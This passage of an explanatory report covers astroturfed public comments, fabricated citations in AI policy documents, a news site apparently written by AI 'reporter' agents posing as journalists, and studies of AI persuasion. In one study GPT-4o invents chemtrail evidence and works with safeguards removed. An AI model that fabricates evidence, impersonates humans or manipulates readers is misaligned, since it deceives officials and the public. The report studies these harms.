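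Two years later Max Weiss, a Harvard undergraduate, ran a test with GPT-2, a forerunner of the language models behind ChatGPT. He used it to write 1,001 comments on Idaho's proposal to change Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. A program submitted them through the federal website, where they made up just over half of the 1,810 comments received. Weiss then told the agency and withdrew them. When he asked people to sort a sample of machine-written and human comments, they were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing. Officials can also check when and from where comments arrived, so they might still have detected the fakes. But the test did show that a language model could word each fake comment differently, which defeats software that looks for duplicates.

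### 20,000 emails about gas heaters

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted 7–5 against rules that would have put a fee on new gas heaters and set rising sales targets for electric ones. The district had estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. Before the vote, it received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. Most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments.

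Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired CiviClick to produce the emails. Klink is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, a leading opponent of the rules. He did not say who paid for the campaign, according to GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, which reprints the Los Angeles Times investigation that exposed it.

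Some of the emails looked odd to the district's staff. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that one thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his agency had written. Several came from the same CiviClick address under different people's names. Staff asked 172 of the supposed senders whether they knew about the emails. Only five replied. Two said they had sent theirs, and three said they knew nothing about them.

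Five replies, three of them denials, are too few to show that 60% of the emails were forged. The forged share of the sample could be anywhere from under 2%, if the other 167 people all sent their emails, to 99%, if none of them did. People may have ignored the district's message because it looked like spam, or because they had forgotten clicking a button months earlier. The three denials are still serious, since they suggest that someone used real people's names without permission. The district drew no conclusion about the whole batch.

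CiviClick says it contacted over half a million people from its database of advocates. That is roughly one email for every 25 people contacted, a rate a campaign could plausibly achieve without forgery. CiviClick could also have forged some of the emails to reach the totals that, according to Klink, it had guaranteed.

It is unclear whether AI wrote the emails. The headline on the GovTech reprint says it did, but the article says it is unclear how the campaign used AI. CiviClick calls itself "AI-powered" and sells a tool that personalises messages. Its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, later denied using AI in this campaign. The Sierra Club, an environmental group that had supported the rules, doubts his denial. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the district has not definitively concluded that AI generated the comments. Which software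 wrote the text makes little difference to the people whose names were used without permission.

Insiders at the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. Klink said they "made a massive difference", but he said so in a sponsored article, and he and CiviClick both benefit from looking effective. The board was also under other pressure. Nearly 40 local governments opposed the rules, by Klink's count, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue if the board penalised gas appliances. About 250 people joined the meeting, and many of those opposed worried about the cost. The rules would have passed 7–5 if two members had switched sides. The emails could have changed two votes, but nobody has shown that they did.

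According to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*, twenty-two state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate the campaign. Their letter also covered emails that a group had sent to the San Francisco Bay Area's air regulator using a similar platform, Speak4. The San Francisco Chronicle found at least ten people whose names had been used in that campaign without their consent. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, which CiviClick had helped generate, and learned that the constituents named as senders had not sent them.

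### Washington's millionaires' tax

After the Washington senate passed the income tax, the bill went to a state house committee, and more than 100,000 names appeared against it on a sign-in page that did not check anyone's identity. One belonged to Victoria Hunt, a state senator co-sponsoring the bill. Another belonged to a union official who supported the tax but was recorded as signing in against it at 4:32 a.m. The Spokesman-Review's *State senator, former congressman among those who allege fraudulent opposition* (2026) reports that Invest in Washington Now, a group campaigning for the tax, had confirmed more than 100 such impersonations and counted at least 22,251 duplicates.

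In Washington State House Democrats' *Finance Chair April Berg on Public Comment Manipulation on the Millionaire’s Tax* (2026), committee chair April Berg said that early checks had found potentially tens of thousands of "fraudulent or duplicate" entries. These are very different problems, because a forged entry misrepresents somebody, while a duplicate may come from a person who clicked twice or from two people with the same name.

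The duplicates do not explain the size of the opposition. Unmitigated Risk's *The Data Doesn’t Support the Narrative* (2026), a blog post critical of the fraud story, analysed 123,289 sign-ins from both sides. Counting each name once and removing names that appeared only at night left about 90,400 names against the tax and 9,100 for it. The post also found that 934 entries in favour of the tax arrived over five hours before dawn on 20 February with no repeated names, when about 60 repeats would be normal, so someone may have been working through a prepared list.

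The post goes too far in calling the remaining names "legitimate", because a forger who entered real names in the afternoon would pass its test. But around 81,000 of the names against the tax would have to be false for the two sides to be equal, and the public evidence of forgery covers far fewer. The safest reading is that somebody impersonated supporters of the tax, that entries on both sides look suspicious, and that far more people signed in against the tax than for it.

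*Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments* (Wilson, 2026) describes the campaign as apparently the first driven by an AI-backed system. The evidence campaigners and legislators made public doesn't establish this. GeekWire's *Group alleges fake sign-ins used to pad apparent opposition* mentions duplicate names entered seconds apart, which suggests automation. But signing in takes only a name, an address and a choice between "pro" and "con", all of which a short script can supply without AI. The page had a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop bots, but campaigns can cheaply hire people to solve them.

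### The UK vaping consultation

In October 2023 the UK government asked the public about its plans to phase out smoking and discourage children from vaping, including a proposal to restrict disposable vapes. The government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports that the health department received 118,756 responses and identified 90,835 of them as coming from bots. The department excluded these and analysed the other 27,921.

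Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore obtained the content of the excluded responses through a freedom of information request and studied it for a paper published in *Tobacco Control* in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), a detailed summary of the paper, says that all but two of the bot responses answered only three questions. Over 99.9% of them opposed restrictions on disposable vapes.

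Counting the invalid responses would have reversed the result. Among valid responses, 79.6% supported restrictions. If every valid respondent answered that question, this would be about 22,200 people, or less than 19% of all 118,756 responses. Maani and Gilmore calculate that opposition would have appeared to be 81.3%. This is the share left after subtracting those 22,200 supporters from the total, so it may include some genuine respondents who were undecided, but the result reverses however they are counted.

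The health department detected the bots because they were crude. Many responses were identical, they arrived rapidly from a small number of internet addresses, and their data did not match the path a person takes through the form. The department would not release the technical details, so Maani and Gilmore could not check its classification. It is very unlikely that 90,000 people all answered the same few questions in the same way, but the department could have discarded a few real responses.

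Several news outlets called the senders "AI bots", including the Guardian and Bowthorpe (2026), in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’*. The paper describes only automated responses. According to the department, these contained only multiple-choice answers and no written text, so a language model would have had nothing to write. Someone could have built a program to submit them decades ago. The episode is good evidence that automated responses can flood a consultation, but it provides no evidence about language models.

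Nobody has identified the sender. Maani and Gilmore think the pattern suggests a coordinated campaign, and note that the tobacco industry has organised mass responses before. In an earlier UK consultation on plain cigarette packets, 665,989 of 668,433 responses came from campaigns. But they say they can't establish from their information who sent the vaping responses or who paid. A vape importer would have had a motive, and so would an annoyed vaper with some programming skill. The student who sent 7.7 million comments on net neutrality did so without industry backing.

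### A tobacco company's comment writer

A 2026 European Union consultation on tobacco rules provides much better evidence of AI-written responses. Philip Morris put up posters in tobacco shops with the slogan "Your Voice Your Choice" and a code to scan by phone. Dutch News' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules* (2026) reports that the code opened a tool that asked multiple-choice questions and then offered a first-person text, which the user could send to the European Commission.

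Two Dutch news organisations, Pointer and NOS, analysed more than 65,000 of the roughly 88,000 responses and judged that AI had written 22,500 of them, mostly through this tool. The National Committee Against Smoking's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026), a French campaign group's account of the findings, reports that users could choose from eleven "important aspects", ten of which were arguments against stricter regulation. It also reports that the tool inserted an argument against regulation that the user had not chosen in at least 50 cases, and that Philip Morris's name appeared only in small print.

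These responses would have misled an official who read the reasons in them, because those reasons came from a menu that a tobacco company had written. Some coverage called the responses "fake citizens", but the people who used the tool were presumably real, and many may have disliked the proposed rules before they scanned anything. An official would therefore often have been right to count them as opponents. In *Motie van het lid Synhaeve c.s*, a motion in the Dutch parliament, Synhaeve (2026) complained that such tools turn citizens into a channel for the industry's commercial position, and said that British American Tobacco had one too.

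The Dutch advertising watchdog later reprimanded Philip Morris, but the reprimand was for breaking the ban on tobacco advertising, according to Dutch News' *Philip Morris rebuked over AI campaign against EU tobacco rules*.

### A dataset of 84 surges

Individual cases can't show how common the problem is. The broadest collection so far is from August 2026, when Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, published a dataset of 84 surges in demand on public bodies. It covers lawsuits, benefit claims, information requests and other services as well as consultations. A language model searched for candidates in 12 countries, and a person reviewed each case. To be included, a case had to meet three conditions:

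1. There is a specific and plausible way in which AI could make it cheaper to use the service, such as drafting a complaint that people can submit online.
2. An official statement or another good source shows that demand changed in a way that fits.
3. A government body or a reputable outside source attributes the change to AI.

Of 2,288 candidate services, fewer than one in 20 met all three criteria. In 87% of those that did, a language model generated text cheaply and people did the rest by hand. Most cases seemed to involve ordinary people acting in good faith, and only a few were organised attempts to overwhelm an office.

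The consultations in the dataset include comments on environmental assessments in Germany, local development plans in the UK and Japan's national energy strategy. In all three, people sent more comments, and the comments were longer or more complex. Authorities in Germany and Japan dismissed some comments in batches, and Japan also blocked certain internet addresses. In the UK, officials began using AI to analyse the sentiment of large numbers of comments. Schmitz and colleagues think these measures appear to work, but that is a judgement about workload. An office can clear its backlog by discarding comments in bulk and still misjudge what the public wants.

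The dataset can't show how much of any surge AI caused. Demand for public services also rises for other reasons, such as a new law or a controversial plan, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT existed. Only 25 of the 84 cases include figures over time. The dataset also can't show how common surges are, because it includes only cases where somebody had already blamed AI. It leaves out surges that nobody noticed or explained, and services where people used AI but demand stayed flat.

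Schmitz and colleagues argue that the cases are still persuasive together, because officials in many countries would have to be making the same mistake independently. But the officials are not fully independent, because they read similar news about AI, and a sudden flood of comments suggests AI as an explanation. The Guardian's description of the vaping responses as the work of AI would have met the third condition, even though those responses contained no text for a language model to write.

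## What has happened in debates over AI policy?

Documents about AI have contained the same kinds of false material as documents about vaping, gas heaters and teenage pregnancy. Their writers almost certainly knew of the risk. One was a government department drafting a national AI plan, and another was a misinformation expert giving sworn evidence.

### South Africa's draft AI policy

On 10 April 2026, South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published a draft national AI policy and gave the public two months to comment. The cabinet had already approved it, according to African News Agency's *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy over fictitious sources*. The policy would have made South Africa one of the few African countries with a national AI policy, as the law firm DLA Piper notes in *Withdrawal of South Africa draft AI policy* (2026).

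On 25 April the news site News24 reported that several academic journals in the reference list were "completely fictitious". The next day the minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the entire draft in a statement on X, reproduced in Fasken's *The hallucinatory irony of it all* (2026). iAfrica cites a letter in which the civil rights group Article One said at least six of the 67 sources were invented. DLA Piper puts the figure at 10% or more of the academic references. Six out of 67 is 9%, so the two figures are consistent if some of the 67 sources were not academic. An official who checked five of the 67 at random would have had a 38% chance of finding an invented one, and checking 20 would have raised the chance to 89%.

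Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026) quotes Malatsi's view that the "most plausible explanation" was AI-generated citations that nobody had properly checked. This was an inference, and the department was still investigating in June. Unlike the White House with its children's health report, Malatsi did not play down the errors. He called them "not a mere technical issue" and said "South Africans deserve better", according to Moonstone's *Draft AI policy scrapped after fake citation findings*.

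ITWeb reports that the department then suspended two officials as a precaution while it investigated, and began enforcing an internal policy on AI use. The formal notice of withdrawal appeared on 12 June, two days after the original deadline for comments. The department planned to send a revised draft to the cabinet by November 2026 and publish it for comment in January 2027, nine months after the first attempt. It still hoped to finish the policy in the financial year that ends in March 2027. If the public gets two months to comment again, the department will have very little time to read the responses.

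Malatsi could have saved time by replacing six references and carrying on, much as Deloitte and the White House did with their reports. But the department was asking the public to comment on a policy and its evidence, and nobody yet knew whether the tool that produced the references had also written the passages that relied on them.

### Kohls v. Ellison

Minnesota restricts spreading *deepfakes* (realistic AI-made imitations of real people) to injure a political candidate or influence an election. In 2024, Christopher Kohls and Mary Franson challenged the law as a violation of free speech and asked a federal court to suspend it. The state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, defended it with written statements from Jevin West of the University of Washington and Jeff Hancock of Stanford. Hancock charged $600 an hour, according to the Minnesota Reformer's *Misinformation expert used AI to draft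 testimony containing misinformation about AI* (2024).

Hancock's statement cited two articles that do not exist and gave a third the wrong authors. One of the invented articles was "The Influence of Deepfake Videos on Political Attitudes and Behavior", supposedly published in 2023 in the *Journal of Information Technology & Politics*. The journal is real but never published such an article, according to TechYes' *Minnesota deepfake bill lawsuit affidavit ai* (2024), a copy of a report from The Verge. Lawyers for Kohls and Franson noticed the false references and, two weeks after the state filed the statement, asked the court to exclude it.

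Hancock explained the two invented articles in a second statement, which Techdirt's *Professor Apologizes For Using Fake AI-Generated Citations* quotes at length. As he reconstructed it, the errors arose like this:

1. He listed the points for each paragraph in Word. Where he meant to add a reference later, he typed the word "cite" in square brackets.
2. He pasted the points for two of the paragraphs into GPT-4o, placeholders included, and asked it to draft a short paragraph from them.
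3. GPT-4o replaced each placeholder with a complete reference to an article that does not exist.
4. He pasted the results back into Word and edited them. The placeholders were gone, so nothing reminded him to add the references he had in mind.

This is believable, because models in Naboulsi's experiment invented far more sources when the prompt asked for citations, and Hancock had unintentionally asked for them. But he was working from memory and could not recall his exact prompts. The opposing lawyers pointed out in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Plaintiffs' Response Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Keith Ellison's Motion* (2024) that ChatGPT keeps a log of past conversations. They had asked for Hancock's logs to be preserved, since these would show what he had typed and how much of the output he had kept.

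Hancock stood by both claims and said he had real sources for them. For the claim that people are more likely to believe deepfake videos than written misinformation, he now cited an editorial he had co-written. The opposing lawyers quoted its statement that people detect deception about equally well in text, audio and video, and another that deepfakes only have "the potential" to do more than verbal deception. Hancock wrote in his own summary of the editorial that misleading video "may" be more likely to be trusted, but he had told the court that it is. This overstatement became visible only when he replaced the invented reference with a real one.

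The state had used Hancock's evidence to argue that *counterspeech*, answering false speech with true speech, cannot undo the harm of deepfakes. The opposing lawyers replied that they had just defeated an AI fabrication by pointing it out. This argument is weak because lawyers, unlike voters watching a video, are paid to check what the other side presents.

In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota excluded Hancock's whole statement. In her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs' Motion*, she accepted that he had not cited false sources on purpose, and she did not blame him for using AI in research. But he had signed the statement under penalty of perjury, and he had not checked its references with the software he normally uses for his academic articles. She wrote that citing fake sources "shatters his credibility with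 this Court", and she denied the state's request to file a corrected version.

Provinzino praised Hancock and Ellison for admitting the errors promptly, but she still excluded Hancock's statement of more than 30 paragraphs because of three bad references. This probably hurt the state less than it might seem, because she kept West's statement, which covered much of the same material, and her ruling on Hancock applied only to the request to suspend the law while the case continued.

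### KPMG's report on AI agents

In 2023 KPMG was one of the firms that Bard falsely accused. In October 2025 it published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, a report on its annual study of how companies treat their customers. One part described how companies in many countries were using AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report* describes the report as designed to sell clients on adopting AI. The report bears on AI policy only indirectly, since it was not a submission to any government, but officials deciding how urgently to regulate AI agents need to know how widely companies use them, and a large consultancy's report is an obvious place to look.

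In June 2026 GPTZero, which sells a tool for checking citations, published *Chasing the Hallucinations*, an investigation of the report's 45 references. It found that:

- 5 pointed accurately to a real source, although three of these had the wrong year or author;
- 28 pointed to a real source with an altered title or other false details;
- 12 were too vague or flawed to match to any source with confidence.

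GPTZero therefore did not show that KPMG had cited any work that doesn't exist. It calls many of the altered references "hallucinations", but most were closer to misattributions. One named Transport for London as the author of a blog post that someone else had written about it.

The case studies had worse problems. Of the 33 references that GPTZero could compare with the claims they accompanied, it judged that 12 supported the claim, seven partly supported it and 14 did not. KPMG cited a 2019 press release as evidence that a Japanese railway was using AI agents to recommend journeys and predict disruption, but the press release did not mention AI. It also cited an article about the Dutch telecoms company KPN that used "agents" to mean people. An article about the Swiss bank UBS did exist under the exact title KPMG gave, but it did not describe AI agents.

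GPTZero concedes that consultancies often use a reference to support only part of a passage. That might excuse some of the partial matches, but it can't excuse the cases involving the railway or KPN. The strongest evidence came from the organisations themselves. According to The Decoder, UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London all disputed what the report said about them, and the Financial Times verified the errors.

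Another alleged error is less convincing. KPMG wrote that 55% of chief executives rank AI as their top investment priority, while another KPMG publication from the same month gave 71%. City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* presents this as the firm contradicting its own data, but GPTZero had said there might be a plausible explanation, such as a different survey.

KPMG removed the report. A spokesperson told City AM that the firm was reviewing the circumstances of its publication and expected staff to follow guidelines on AI, including human checks of content and sources. The spokesperson did not say whether anyone had used AI to write the report. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed. GPTZero theorizes that somebody asked an AI research tool for examples of companies using AI agents, and that the tool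 added agents to stories that had none. The errors fit that theory well, because a person might shorten a title or two but would be unlikely to paraphrase nearly all of them and repeatedly name the subject of an article as its author.

Several trade publications and a Czech newspaper covered the report before KPMG withdrew it, and GPTZero found ChatGPT and Gemini citing it.

### The Wire by Acutus

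In April 2026 a "Michael Chen" emailed Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, a group that campaigns on AI policy. Chen claimed to be a reporter for a news site called The Wire by Acutus and wanted a comment for a story about an AI bill in Tennessee. The email gave the story's full title in advance, framed the issue in loaded terms and offered only a written interview. Calvin forwarded it to Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a nonprofit that investigates AI companies and promotes AI safety.

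Johnston published *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* on 24 April in Model Republic, the Midas Project's publication. He is an advocate in this debate and says that an anonymous account linked to the same political network had attacked him personally. His description of how the site worked rests mostly on files that anyone could open in a browser, so it requires less trust in him than his claims about who paid for it.

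Johnston found no reporter named Michael Chen with any public link to the site, which had no bylines or named editors. The email came from a general address for reporters. Pangram, a machine-text detector, classed the email as fully AI-generated. Johnston also ran the detector on all 94 articles the site had published since its launch on 29 December 2025. It classed 69% as fully AI-generated, 28% as partly AI-generated, and only three articles as human-written. Detectors make mistakes, but only an extremely inaccurate one would flag 91 of the 94 articles if humans had written them all.

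The site's code was more revealing. When a browser opened the site, it also downloaded code for the private pages where the operators created articles. Those pages contained a form with a field for "AI Background Context", another for questions that an "AI interviewer" could ask, and a button labelled "Generate Story Draft". Other text referred to a "reporter agent" that would submit interviews for review. Johnston calls his reconstruction of the process a best guess, but the button very probably generated draft articles.

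A public data file contained the site's articles and their editing histories. An AI reviewer listed problems in areas such as quotations and sources, and somebody, presumably a person, marked each problem as resolved. The median time between resolving the first problem and the last was 44 seconds, and publication typically followed 10 seconds later. The operators published 42 of the 94 articles while the reviewer's overall verdict was still "needs_revision".

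The 44 seconds began only when someone resolved the first problem, so an editor could have spent an hour reading before then. Landymore, in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, mistakenly gives them as the time for the entire review. The site published 42 articles that its own software had marked as unready, which is better evidence that nobody was taking much care.

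Together, this evidence makes it nearly certain that AI wrote most of the site. The evidence that "Michael Chen" was a program working on its own is a little weaker. The code shows that the operators had built, or planned to build, an automated interviewer, but a person could still have emailed Calvin by hand. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in advanced AI development, says in *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* that it received an email under the same name in February. People also seem to have chosen the subjects and supplied background material. Several articles quoted unnamed Republican insiders whose opinions conveniently suited the articles, and Johnston suspects that the operators gave the AI those quotations.

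Johnston documented disguised authorship. The site called itself independent journalism, hid who ran it and approached people through a reporter who almost certainly does not exist. He does not report any invented studies. Many of the quotations he examined came from existing web pages, and at least one came from Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School, who had agreed to comment. However, Johnston did not describe checking every source in the 94 articles, so some may contain fabricated citations.

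### Who paid for the site?

Johnston's headline also said that "OpenAI's super PAC appears to be funding it". A super PAC is an American political fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. This one, Leading the Future, was set up to oppose state-level AI regulation and support pro-AI candidates, according to Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists*. Johnston connected it to Acutus through a series of associations:

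1. Only four posts on X linked to the site. Patrick Hynes, president of the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, wrote one of them and reposted another.
2. Articles on the site often suited Novus's clients, who include drug makers and home builders. One article quoted Hynes himself without disclosing any connection.
3. Novus also lists the political consultancy Targeted Victory as a client.
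4. The chief executive of Targeted Victory, Zac Moffatt, co-founded Leading the Future.
5. About 15% of the site's articles were about AI, and they tended to repeat Leading the Future's arguments.

The posts and the favoured clients are fair evidence that Novus was involved in the site. The evidence linking Novus to Leading the Future is weaker, because Targeted Victory has other clients and could have hired Novus to work for any of them. Johnston had no invoice, contract or witness. He was more cautious in his text than in his headline, writing that "if I'm right" the super PAC "may be" using Acutus. Landymore calls the links to OpenAI circumstantial. Johnston's article contains no response from Hynes or Novus.

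Leading the Future responded that it had not known about Acutus and did not use it, according to a statement quoted in Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry. The group added that a "third-party vendor" appeared to have used the platform without its knowledge, and that it had ended the vendor's engagement. The admission about the vendor strengthens Johnston's case considerably. But in the quoted statement, the group does not name the vendor or say whether the vendor used Acutus on the group's behalf. It is still unproven that Leading the Future ordered the articles or knew that it was paying for them.

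The link to OpenAI as a company is even weaker. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Anna Brockman gave Leading the Future $25 million. OpenAI says in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that they donated in a personal capacity, that the company has never donated to a super PAC, and that it does not direct this one. It also says that groups working on AI policy should not use astroturfing.

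Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, a nonprofit affiliated with the super PAC Leading the Future, named OpenAI in a text message in May as one of four entities that funded the project. Leamer later wrote that the "corporate funders all have a say". OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied that the company had given any money. Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for the Brockmans, who donated to the super PAC, which by Leamer's account funds Build American AI. That would reconcile the statements about money but would not explain the remark about having a say. PauseAI's claim that the trail of ownership appears to lead back to OpenAI goes well beyond this evidence.

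Transformer reports that in June Build American AI admitted an outside vendor was behind several anonymous X accounts that Johnston and the journalist Taylor Lorenz had exposed. Obsolete describes two accounts that the pair had connected to the group. One mocked people who fear AI. The other, "John Doomer", pretended to be someone who fears AI and posted violent images, including a picture of an assault rifle. An invented extremist can do more harm than an invented study because it discredits real people who hold milder versions of the same view.

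Acutus probably persuaded hardly anyone. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reports that the site had almost no readers and had published nothing new since Johnston exposed it. But its operators may also have been writing for AI systems. Johnston found files that invited AI companies' software to read the site, so a chatbot could have repeated its claims to someone who had never heard of Acutus.

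### Cases on each side of the debate

The two documents with clearly invented references came from a South African ministry and an expert witness for Minnesota, both arguing for some kind of AI rules. KPMG's report exaggerated how far companies had adopted AI agents, which suits those who sell them. The disguised material, from Acutus and the anonymous accounts, attacked supporters of regulation. In January 2026, *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) also reported suspiciously similar posts from more than a dozen conservative influencers against the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would block exports of advanced AI chips to China. The similarities suggest coordination but don't prove that anyone paid for the posts.

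The known cases are too few to show that supporters of regulation tend to invent references and opponents tend to invent people, and each came to light because somebody had a reason to look. Lawyers for Kohls and Franson wanted to discredit the state's expert. The Midas Project investigates AI companies, so it is much more likely to discover a fake news site that attacks safety campaigners than one that supports them. A group that favours regulation could buy the same software. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) describes a set of disguised news sites that favoured Democrats in key US House races. Their origin is unknown and they have no evident connection to AI policy, but they show that the method isn't confined to one party.

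Opponents of regulation also used a misleading citation in *Kohls v. Ellison*, with no sign that AI was involved. To discredit West, the lawyers for Kohls and Franson quoted a book he had co-written, in which he said that regulating misinformation conflicts with the US Constitution's protection of free speech. Provinzino read the rest of the paragraph and saw that the lawyers had left out its statement that a democracy's need for reliable information could justify government regulation of social media.

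None of these documents was a response to a public consultation on AI, so they can't show how much invented evidence such consultations receive. A researcher could compare the two sides fairly by checking every reference in a random sample of supporters' and opponents' responses to one consultation on an AI law.

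## Does fabricated evidence persuade people?

In experiments, language models that make false claims can change people's minds within minutes, but it is harder to tell whether the false claims cause the change. The best current answer is that models persuade by offering a lot of apparent evidence, and that inventing some of it helps mainly when little real evidence is available. Most of this research measures false claims of any kind, and only one of the experiments below tested references.

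### Permission to invent

In April 2024 Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, a study with 3,832 participants. People rated their support for a statement, such as "emotional AI companions should be regulated", from 1 to 7, read an argument for it of about 250 words, and rated it again. Claude models wrote some of the arguments in response to four prompts. One prompt let the model make up facts, statistics and "credible" sources. The others asked for logical reasoning, an expert's mix of rhetorical techniques, or a compelling case.

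The prompt that allowed invention produced the most persuasive arguments overall. Anthropic suggested that people may not always verify what they read. That is plausible, but these participants were filling in a survey and had little reason to verify anything. The prompts also differed in ways other than honesty, so the inventions may not explain all of the difference in persuasiveness. Most participants either kept their original rating or raised it by one point.

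### More claims, less accuracy

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 people in the UK chat with one of 19 models about political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. Models prompted only to be as persuasive as they could moved opinions by 8.3 points. Prompting them to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points, more than storytelling, moral appeals or any of the other strategies achieved. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

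The most persuasive models also became less accurate when the prompt asked for facts. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would shift opinions by 15.9 points and make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average set-up made 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. A person would therefore hear about seven inaccurate claims instead of one. (An AI model did the fact-checking, and its scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. "Inaccurate" here meant a score of 50 or less out of 100, which can include exaggerations and wrong figures as well as inventions.)

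David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). He thinks a model that has to keep producing facts eventually runs out of good ones. A model is in the same position when the leaf-blower campaigner asks it for three studies and only one exists.

Officials mostly read documents, so the effect of a written message matters more here than the effect of a conversation with a chatbot. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, about two-thirds as much as a conversation with it.

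Rand also worked on a study by Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature* in December 2025, in which chatbots argued for election candidates. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while a model supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. About a third of the effect remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (*Artificial intelligence*, Nature Asia, 2025), and voters outside the study can end the chat.

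The chatbots became far less persuasive when Lin and colleagues stopped them from using facts. Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but in all three countries the models supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims. In the United States, the less accurate side also persuaded less. This is only weak evidence against the idea that lies persuade better, because the two sides were promoting different candidates to different voters.

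Later experiments support the importance of evidence, but more of it is not always more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) pitted models against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The models out-persuaded the debaters by 4.6 points and wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had since received coaching. But in *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, telling the AI to be brief halved the length of its replies and cut the number of claims by about a third without detectably weakening its effect. The effect weakened detectably only when the AI could not use facts and reasoned counterarguments.

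### Did the false claims do the persuading?

In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. However, the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this test could hardly have detected a benefit from lying. In a more informative comparison across all conditions, they found no sign that a larger number of inaccurate claims was associated with more persuasion, for a given total number of claims.

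*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) came closer to varying truthfulness directly. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it. In one extreme case, GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour, and the participant's confidence in the theory rose from 49% to 99%. The table gives the average changes in belief, on a 100-point scale, from the three experiments that used GPT-4o.

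| Version of GPT-4o | False claims when arguing for the theory | Rise in belief when arguing for it | Fall in belief when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 26.5% | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard | 22.8% | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 5.9% | 4.6 | 11.0 |

The model was about as persuasive when promoting conspiracy theories as when debunking them if it was not told to be accurate, although about nine in ten of the theories were false. Telling it to be accurate made it nearly two-thirds less persuasive when promoting the theories, but reduced its persuasiveness little or not at all when debunking them. The model made about as many checkable claims per conversation with the instruction as without it, so the number of claims doesn't explain the drop.

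Part of the loss came from refusals. In about 15% of the conversations where the instructed model was supposed to promote a theory, it refused, and often argued against the theory instead. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations, so it must have risen by about eight in the rest. Roughly four points of the seven-point difference from the standard model therefore came from weaker arguments, and three from refusals. Costello and colleagues attribute the loss largely to refusals, but these figures don't quite support that. The instruction may also have made the model's tone more hesitant, so the missing falsehoods may not account for all four points.

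Lying helps with conspiracy theories but apparently not with political issues, probably because most political issues have real evidence on both sides. A model can cite plenty of real evidence when arguing about taxes or immigration, but not when arguing for chemtrails. If this is right, an advocate with a bad case gains more from invented evidence than one with a good case, who gains little and risks a scandal. No experiment has tested this explanation by varying how much real evidence is available.

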